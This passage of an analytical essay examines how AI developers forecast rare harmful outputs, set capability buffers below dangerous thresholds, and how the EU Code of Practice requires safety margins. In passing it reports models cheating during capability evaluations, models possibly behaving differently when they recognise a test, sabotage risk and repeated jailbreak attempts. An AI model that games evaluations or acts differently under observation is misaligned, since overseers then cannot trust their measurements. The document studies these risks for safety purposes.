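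Unlike the tail fit, the simulation can estimate the rates of only those failures common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that could happen almost 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

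### Where the forecasts break down

Tests stop predicting failures in later use when users look for failures, because those users choose the load, here the queries, as attackers on a cipher do. Someone who finds a query that fails one time in 60 can send it 60 times, with about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and can also share it with others. Jones and colleagues modelled people who try many queries but don't learn from the replies.

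*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes a way to predict from a small number of attempts how often an attack will succeed after many, though only for known attacks. Success rates rise with repeated attempts faster for some attacks than for others, so the rate on a first attempt is a poor guide to the rate after many.

New uses can make forecasts less reliable even without attackers. When a developer connects a chatbot to email or a company's files, users start to make requests that appear in no earlier record. An updated model may also fail on different queries from its predecessor, so its developer has to measure the elicitation probabilities again. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so counting the earlier model's failures would not have revealed it. Williams and colleagues found in a retrospective check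 that simulating the new model's replies would have exposed the behavior before release.

Harm from a long series of actions is even harder to forecast, because the elicitation probability of a single answer doesn't capture how actions interact. A model that works as an agent may take hundreds of steps, such as editing files and running programs. If each step had an independent one in 100,000 chance of causing harm, a task of 200 steps would have a chance of about one in 500. In practice the steps aren't independent, because one mistake changes the situation for every later step, and several steps that look harmless may cause harm together.

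Angell and colleagues propose extending importance sampling to conversations by simulating the user, but did not test this. The corrections for each turn multiply together, so a twofold difference per turn grows to about a millionfold after 20 turns. Williams and colleagues have made some progress on simulating an agent's surroundings. When their simulation used past tool results, a copy of the code and other aids, a model trying to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. This makes tests more realistic, but finding rare disasters would still take a very large number of sessions.

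### Verdict on the six conditions

Developers can count queries and estimate failure probabilities, although both depend on a grader that recognises harm. More queries never reduce the chance of at least one failure, but a more alarming request is not always more likely to get a harmful answer. Slightly rewording a request can change that probability by several orders of magnitude, even when the distribution over many queries has a smooth tail. Developers have many records of ordinary use but few of extreme cases, and the records go out of date as use changes. The forecasts suit ordinary users but can be badly wrong for people looking for failures. A developer can test the exact model it will release, but the model's instructions and tools may change within weeks, and each new model needs new measurements.

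## Buffers below dangerous capability levels in developers' policies

A model that almost never gives a harmful answer in ordinary use may still be able to help someone make a biological weapon. Several AI developers have therefore named capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. Because a model's abilities grow during training, it could pass a threshold without its developer noticing. To prevent this, some developers design their tests to trigger action at a lower level. The gap between that level and the threshold is the buffer.

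In the terms used for ropes and wings, the load is the model's ability, and the strength is the greatest ability that the existing safeguards can handle. Further training raises the load, and the developer can raise the strength by improving protection against theft and misuse. A buffer gives the developer time to raise the strength before the load reaches it.

### The sixfold buffer of 2023

Anthropic (2023) described this mechanism in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic placed its models at level 2 at the time. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of an ability to copy themselves and survive without human help. A model also counted as level 3 if it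 could meet either condition after extra work costing less than 1% of its original training cost, because someone who stole the model could do that work too.

Developers can't easily stop just short of a threshold because, according to Anthropic, they train models in discrete sizes, testing a half-trained model takes effort, and serious tests take a long time. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger slightly below the level of concern. It would repeat them after every fourfold rise in "effective compute" and every three months, and it aimed for a sixfold buffer.

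Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Better training methods produce a more capable model from the same compute, and effective compute is meant to count this gain as well. Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvement in methods. Suppose a developer doubles its compute and also improves its methods, and the new model performs as well as one trained by the old methods on eight times the original compute. Effective compute has then risen eightfold, so new tests are due.

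If a test triggers at 1 unit of effective compute, a sixfold buffer puts the threshold at 6 units. In the worst case, a model does not trigger the test just below 1 unit, and the next test comes just below 4. That test triggers, and effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model reaches the threshold. Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could continue while the testers worked. If a training run reaches 4 units after 60 days at a steady rate, it will reach 6 after 90, which gives the testers 30 days.

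When a test triggered, Anthropic would switch on the safeguards for the next level if they were ready, and otherwise pause training and study the model. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them. If the test turned out to have triggered too early, when the model wasn't close to dangerous, Anthropic could write a new test and update the policy before resuming training.

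Nobody could check whether Anthropic's tests provided the sixfold buffer it was aiming for. To know that a test triggers at one sixth of the threshold, a developer has to know how much effective compute produces the dangerous ability. Boeing and NASA learned where their structures failed by breaking some of them, but in 2023 no developer knew of a model that had reached level 3, so Anthropic had nothing to calibrate its tests against.

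### What Anthropic put in its place

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer a year later but kept a precise buffer as an aspiration. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about how large a buffer should be.

| Version | When Anthropic assesses its models | Required distance below a threshold |
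|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | every 4× effective compute and every 3 months | target of 6× effective compute |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | every 4× effective compute or 6 months | "sufficiently far below", with no number |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | a risk report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analysis for much more capable models | none fixed |

Anthropic lengthened the interval in version 2 partly because testing every three months had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it had fallen short of the first version. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged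 the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) put the burden of proof on the company, which had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold even if someone improved it after training with widely available techniques. If it couldn't, it had to treat the model as if it had passed the threshold. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them.

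This rule resembles NASA's practice of designing rocket shells to a lower bound on their strength. Safeguards apply earlier when the tests can show less, so the margin widens with the uncertainty and nobody has to calculate it. But the rule depends on the developer's judgement of what it has ruled out. For AI research, version 2.2 also used an easier ability as a checkpoint, which was doing a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that couldn't do those tasks clearly couldn't replace a researcher.

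By February 2026 that judgement had become harder. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but said that ruling out this ability required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Instead of relying on those assessments alone, it began publishing reports on the risk that its models might sabotage its work.

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy as its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic justified this separation by arguing that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave the lead to developers with weaker protections, and so make the world less safe. The new version also replaces preset lists of safeguards for future models with a requirement to argue that the risk is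 low.

The change reduced the effect of a warning. In 2023, a triggered test meant a pause unless the next safeguards were ready. Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model mainly when the company has a clear lead, or when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show they have contained the risk. It may still choose to pause in other cases. A buffer gives a developer more time, but the developer uses up that time if it keeps training at the same pace.

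### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) called its thresholds "critical capability levels". DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Its early-warning tests were meant to leave an adequate buffer to cover the gap between rounds. The sixfold buffer that Anthropic had aimed for would only just cover a sixfold interval, so DeepMind would need a larger one to have any margin. It did not say how large its buffer would be.

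In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. It responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards. This is how a buffer should work, since the alert led the company to act while the model was still below the critical level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, "High" and "Critical". In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it took the same precaution for cyberattacks with GPT-5.3-Codex. As under Anthropic's second policy, the safeguards came into force because OpenAI could not rule out that the models had reached the High level.

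This practice deals with uncertainty about the model at the time of the test. It doesn't by itself allow for what the model will be able to do months later, after users have found better ways to use it or the developer has trained it further. An alert threshold can allow for that growth if the developer can estimate how fast it will be.

### How much further work adds to a score

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform at its full ability in a test. If testers put in less effort than a later user or someone who steals the model, the model will seem weaker than it is, and the real buffer will be smaller than the test suggests.

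In 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured the effect of such work. It tested agents built on several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, research questions and simple hacking exercises.

| Version tested | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before OpenAI's further training | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 as of June 2023, same simple agent | 30% ± 6 |
| The same model with METR's best agent | 38% ± 6 |

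OpenAI's own further training raised the score most, by about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent. METR's additions included better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. They raised the score by only 8 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The study suggests that testing a model before its final training can miss roughly a generation of progress, and that later improvements by outsiders may be modest. The second conclusion is weaker because METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, tried a limited set of techniques, and expected substantial room for improvement. These models are also more than three years old.

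*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed many such techniques and expressed each gain as the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. On those figures, one good technique discovered after a test could use up most of a sixfold buffer. However, the gains apply to particular benchmarks, and if a developer already uses a technique in its tests, the results include that technique's gain.

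### Growth between two tests

METR also measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. If a horizon doubles every D days, then over t days it grows by a factor of

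2^(t/D)

Over six months (about 183 days), this gives an increase by a factor of 2^(183/196), or about 1.9, at the slower rate and 2^(183/89), or about 4.2, at the faster one.

Suppose a developer decides that a model with a horizon of 40 hours needs stronger safeguards, and that it will test every six months. The test should trigger at 40/1.9, or about 21 hours, at the slower rate, and at 40/4.2, or about 9.5 hours, at the faster rate. If the developer planned for the slower rate but capabilities grew at the faster one, it could test a model at 20 hours, take no action, and have a model at 84 hours by the next test.

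The same calculation works in effective compute. Anthropic's example of a doubled rate of progress starts with compute and efficiency each tripling in a year, which raises effective compute ninefold. At that rate, effective compute triples in six months, and a sixfold buffer lasts nearly ten months. At double the rate, effective compute grows ninefold in six months and 81-fold in a year, and the buffer lasts less than five months. Testing after every fourfold rise would still catch this growth, because tests would fall due about every four months instead of every eight. But effective compute doesn't fully capture gains from fine-tuning and better tools, so version 2.2 used calendar months for those because Anthropic had no better measure.

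Measurement error can be larger than the growth. In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference that would take more than 13 months of growth at a doubling time of 89 days. In the example with a threshold of 40 hours, the lowest figure would put the model a little above the early trigger, and the other two well past the threshold.

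A buffer that covered both growth of 4.2 times and an error of 24 times would have to be about 100 times wide, the product of the two, so the test would have to trigger at 40/100 hours, or 24 minutes. METR's figures show that models had passed that point by early 2025, so the test would have triggered too long ago to help a developer decide when to act. A buffer of practical size could work only if the developer brought its measurement error much closer to the few percent that aircraft makers achieve.

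A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it and so bias the result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment.

### The dispute over sudden gains

All these calculations assume that ability grows steadily. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases where it seemed to jump instead. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In arithmetic, for example, GPT-3 models scored near zero until 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. If a dangerous ability appeared like this, a test could find no sign of it in one model, and the next larger model could already be past the threshold.

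Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, answered that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right. If the steps are independent, the success rate is

p¹⁰

When p rises from 63% to 93%, the success rate rises from 1% to about 50%, so the score seems to jump even though the underlying skill has improved gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the improvement looked smooth.

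This is useful to a developer who wants an early warning. Testers can anticipate the change by measuring success on single steps, or by running enough trials to distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. Forecasts of rare model outputs use the same idea.

But giving partial credit doesn't make the danger grow smoothly. Someone trying to make a weapon needs every step to work, so an all-or-nothing score may describe the real risk better. Testers also have to know what the steps are. If they leave out the hardest one, their measurements will rise steadily while the actual ability stays at zero, or the ability may appear without warning once the model can do that step. A smooth measure therefore helps only if someone has worked out how it relates to the harm.

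The rate of progress can also change unexpectedly, as evidence from 2026 indicates. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A buffer that would have lasted 12 months at the old rate would last a little over 6 at the new one, or between 4 and 8 across the interval. Scores rose without any isolated leap, but anyone who sized a buffer by extending the earlier trend would have made it too small.

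An index also averages many tasks, so it can rise smoothly while one ability jumps. In August 2026, Anthropic still named sudden change with scale as a limitation of its misalignment assessment. The debate has moved some way towards Schaeffer and colleagues' view of how to measure progress, but their argument doesn't guarantee that developers will have enough warning of a particular dangerous ability.

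### Crossing the threshold for automated research

One of Anthropic's own thresholds covers the kind of acceleration METR measured. The company worries that AI systems that speed up AI research could bring on every other danger faster than it can prepare. Under version 3.4 of its policy, its models cross this threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. They also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automated research is plausibly the cause of the doubling.

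Anthropic revised this definition twice in five months. In April 2026 it clarified that progress must double, which is more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company said that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". There is a reasonable argument for each revision, but a developer that defines its own threshold can raise it when a model gets close, much as NASA loosened its rules on cracked turbine blades.

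According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August report that it did not believe its models had reached the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

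On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing with the US financial regulator, in which Anthropic based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

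About three months passed between the August report and the declaration, which is within the interval the policy allows between reports. METR's estimate of 1.9 is almost exactly the required doubling, but its confidence interval extends well to either side, so no measurement could have shown on which day Anthropic crossed the threshold. Because the definition uses the word "expects", the company could act on a forecast before the evidence was complete, which partly replaces the old buffer.

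Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public can't recalculate the margin the way it can for a cipher, and has to rely on the judgement of METR and Anthropic.

### The case for buffers

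Anthropic introduced its 2023 buffer to avoid "ever training a model that presents risks we aren't prepared to handle", but never claimed that the buffer made a model safe. The buffer gives the company time to prepare before a model reaches the dangerous level, which matters because better security against theft may require new research. It also allows for testing errors. If someone later got more capability out of a released model than the testers had, Anthropic expected that it would seldom have to withdraw the model, because the model would still be some way below the dangerous level.

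That argument still holds without the number. An alert at roughly the right time is better than none. METR found that the July models posed little catastrophic risk even if they had crossed the line, which is what one would hope for from an early warning. Developers could also base buffers on easier abilities, as Anthropic did with its two-to-eight-hour software tasks. Version 3.4 acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for AI research. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to apply a safety margin.

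The strongest objection is that a buffer of unknown size can give false confidence. A company may report that its model is "sufficiently far below" a threshold when its tests could be wrong by a factor of ten. The burden of proof in version 2 is a fairly good answer, because uncertainty then counts against releasing the model without safeguards. But this works only if the company actually applies the safeguards, and the later policy contains fewer unconditional commitments to do so.

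### Verdict on the six conditions

Developers can use effective compute and time horizons as scales, but neither measures danger, and results for the same model can differ 24-fold. More ability generally means more risk, although a model that passes a hard test may fail an easier one. General scores rise fairly smoothly, but success at a long task can rise steeply, and the rate of progress can change. Developers have tested few models near the thresholds and have no record of failures from which to calculate a distribution. Thieves and malicious users will look for ways to get more out of a model than the testers did. A model in use also differs from the tested version once somebody adds tools or trains it further. A buffer is meant to cover that difference, but developers cannot yet say how large the buffer needs to be.

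## The safety margin required by the EU Code of Practice

AI companies can change or drop the buffers they set for themselves, but the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. It must cover much the same uncertainties as an engineer's safety factor, but the Code doesn't specify the margin's size or unit.

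### The Code's legal status

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a large scale. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter, which came out on 10 July 2025 in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies have signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must show compliance with the Act in some other way.

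The European Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

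The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. If a company's answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself. In November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

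### Measures 4.1 and 7.2

Under Measure 4.1, a signatory first defines "systemic risk tiers" for each risk it has identified, which are levels of ability similar to the capability thresholds in company policies. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. A signatory may use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks the Code names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

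The signatory then uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and accounts for three kinds of uncertainty. The last column of the table gives the counterpart of each uncertainty for a hoist.

| Uncertainty | Examples in the Code | On a hoist |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk | the model's abilities improve after the test | someone adds a second sack |
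| Assessment | testers fail to draw out the model's full ability, or similar assessments have been wrong before | the scale reads too low |
| Safeguards | someone circumvents, disables or subverts them | someone cuts into the rope |

According to Hansson, safety factors also cover human error and unknown failure mechanisms. Measure 4.1 mentions neither, although a record of past assessments would reflect some human errors. Another measure requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

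If the risks are unacceptable, or can be expected to become so soon, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to reduce them before proceeding. The signatory may have to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then reassess the risks.

Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, including "details of the safety margins incorporated". The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The signatory must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

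### Comparison with a building code

The Eurocodes require designers to multiply the weight of a crowd by 1.5. They tie such factors to a target reliability index, which is 3.8 for ordinary buildings. An inspector can repeat the calculation and reject a beam that falls short.

The Code of Practice sets no safety factor or target. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. Measure 3.4 also lets signatories express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Suppose a signatory rates a model's risk as moderate and would refuse to release the model only if the risk were critical. The margin is then the difference between those two ratings, and an inspector can't calculate whether it is large enough.

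The lack of numerical targets was deliberate. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators and said not to expect any in the final version. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin nevertheless describes the duty as one to "quantify the safety margin", which would be stricter than Measure 4.1.

The Code does use numbers elsewhere, suggesting at least 20 business days for most model evaluations and calling for encryption with at least 256-bit security. One kind of attacker that a signatory's security must withstand is a group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. That attacker is a design load, much like the snow load in a building code. Security engineers can describe an attacker's staff and budget, but nobody has an equally clear unit for a model's ability to help with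 a biological weapon.

### METR's template and the companies' wording

Each signatory has to write a framework that explains how it manages these risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies, based mainly on the Code. It commits the company to "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty" and then largely repeats the three kinds of uncertainty in Measure 4.1. Its summary states that "safety margins are applied based on uncertainty levels". Another METR version of the template refers to "safety margins to account for uncertainty in measurements". None of these passages quantifies the margins.

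The template defines tiers much more precisely. A model reaches the example tier for cyberattacks when it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR warns that the template may not fully adhere to the Code or reflect METR's own idea of a good framework.

Anthropic's policy is no more precise about margins. Version 2.2, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares with the Code, gives no number for the margin, and neither do later versions.

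The reports sent to the AI Office may contain more detail. Signatories must normally submit them unredacted, but they only have to publish a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary. The AI Office could therefore know the size of a margin that the public can't check.

### What a signatory would have to measure

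METR's example tier for cyberattacks shows what a numerical margin would involve. The tier is at eight hours, so a model that can solve one-hour challenges half the time is three doublings of challenge length below it.

The signatory expects better tools and further training to add one doubling before its next report in six months, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It also expects that its testers missed half a doubling of the model's ability, with a standard deviation of 0.7. That leaves an expected distance of 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 doublings. If the two errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.7²), or about 0.86. The reliability index is then

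β = 1.5/0.86 ≈ 1.7

With a normal distribution, the model has about a 4% chance of reaching the tier within six months. To meet the Eurocode's index of 3.8, it would have to start about 4.8 doublings below the tier, where it could solve only challenges of up to about 18 minutes.

These inputs are invented, and a signatory would have trouble replacing them with real ones. It could estimate growth by testing the same model at release and again six months later. It could estimate what its testers missed by comparing their results with the best results anyone later got from the same model. It would need to do this for many models to learn how widely the errors vary, but developers release only a few leading models a year. Older models may also be a poor guide to new ones.

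The number of attempts allowed in a test can change the result. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists "pass@5" results among the methods developers report, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that solves a challenge on 20% of independent attempts has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five. Its score is therefore below the tier's 50% when measured on single attempts but above it on pass@5. The Code requires testers to match the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage, so they have to decide how many attempts an attacker would make.

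Safeguards have to be measured separately. For biological and chemical weapons, METR's template requires thousands of hours of testing without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. If testers find none in 3,000 hours, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that similar testers would find fewer than one per 1,000 hours on average. At that rate, attackers who spend 100,000 hours might still find up to 100. Attackers may also be more skilled than the testers, and one who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with the others.

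Finally, somebody has to choose a target. METR's template cites an example from another framework that allows at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The 4% calculated above can't be compared with this limit, because the 4% is the chance that a model reaches a level of ability. To make the comparison, the signatory would also have to estimate how often models at that level lead to damage.

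### Showing a margin with easier tasks

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis et al., 2024) suggests that a developer could demonstrate a margin by testing a model on component or proxy tasks of graded difficulty. A component task is one part of the dangerous activity, and a proxy task is a safer activity that needs similar skills. If a model fails even the easier tasks, it is presumably some way from being able to carry out the dangerous activity.

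This is practical because a developer can run such tests without waiting for a dangerous model. Anthropic did something similar when it used two-to-eight-hour software tasks as a checkpoint for automated research. The grades also provide a rough scale, since a model that fails at the second of five grades has a larger margin than one that fails at the fifth.

The size of that room is harder to establish because the five grades give only an order. The step from the fourth to the fifth may take two years of progress or two months. Developers could estimate how long each step takes by recording when successive models passed each grade, but those dates would only show the pace of past progress.

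The method also assumes that a model must master easier tasks before it can do harder ones. This is not always true. KataGo beat the best human players while misjudging positions that a novice could exploit. Testing component tasks can also overstate the safety margin when people and models work together. If an attack has five parts and a model can do only three, an attacker who can do the other two already has all the help he needs, even though the model seems to be two parts short.

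The value of a proxy task depends on how well it represents the real danger. METR's template warns that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to the capacity for real-world harm. Graded tasks therefore can't yet show that a margin is large enough. They can still give useful early warnings, and failure on a truly necessary component is strong evidence that a model can't complete an attack alone.

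### The case for open wording

A fixed numerical margin would have been hard to justify in 2025. Anthropic had already dropped its sixfold buffer for lack of evidence. A single number would also have to cover risks as different as cyberattacks and manipulation, which have no common unit. If the number were too low, companies could comply with it and still be unsafe.

Open wording can also become stricter as methods improve. The Code often requires signatories to use at least the state of the art, so a margin that was appropriate in 2025 may not be in 2027. The chairs who led the drafting called for regular reviews and continuing guidance from the AI Office, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows what such guidance can look like. It interprets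 another open-ended part of the Code, on who in a company is responsible for managing risk, by drawing up a detailed checklist from practices in other safety-critical industries.

Reports under Measure 7.2 could also gradually build a record for AI like the flight data that came to support the safety factor of 1.5 for aircraft.

### The case against it

A signatory to the Code defines its own risk tiers, chooses its own safety margin and justifies both. A company that wants to release a model quickly therefore has a reason to call a small margin appropriate. The AI Office can reject a poor justification, but it has no agreed minimum to cite. The aircraft factor, by contrast, was a number from the start, so engineers could test wings against it and argue about whether it was too low.

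A margin without a number can also shrink unnoticed. If a company's reports call its margin "appropriate" in both March and September, an inspector can't tell from that word whether the model has moved closer to the next tier. Feynman could criticise NASA's looser rules on cracked turbine blades more easily because he could compare the required running times.

The Commission could fix part of this problem without setting a common number. It could require each signatory to state its margin in whatever unit its tiers use, and to predict the model's scores at the next report. The AI Office could then compare the predictions with the results. The Code already supports much of this, since it requires tiers to be measurable and frameworks to estimate when the company's models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. Companies with a record of poor predictions would have to keep wider margins.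 This seems better than imposing a universal factor that nobody can justify or keeping a requirement too vague to check.

### Verdict on the six conditions

The Code requires measurable tiers but not a measurable margin. Its tiers assume that more capable models are riskier, which is generally reasonable, although a less capable model with weak safeguards can be more dangerous than a more capable one with strong safeguards. Reports every six months will catch gradual changes, but a model's capabilities could jump between reports. Signatories must consider how accurate past assessments were, but they have too few to estimate the chance of a large error. They must also test safeguards under attack, but the Code doesn't specify how much resistance is enough. Because a model in use can differ from the one tested, signatories must reassess the model before releasing a deliberate change that materially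 alters its capabilities. Users can still give the model new tools between assessments, and signatories have to judge how much margin to leave for that.
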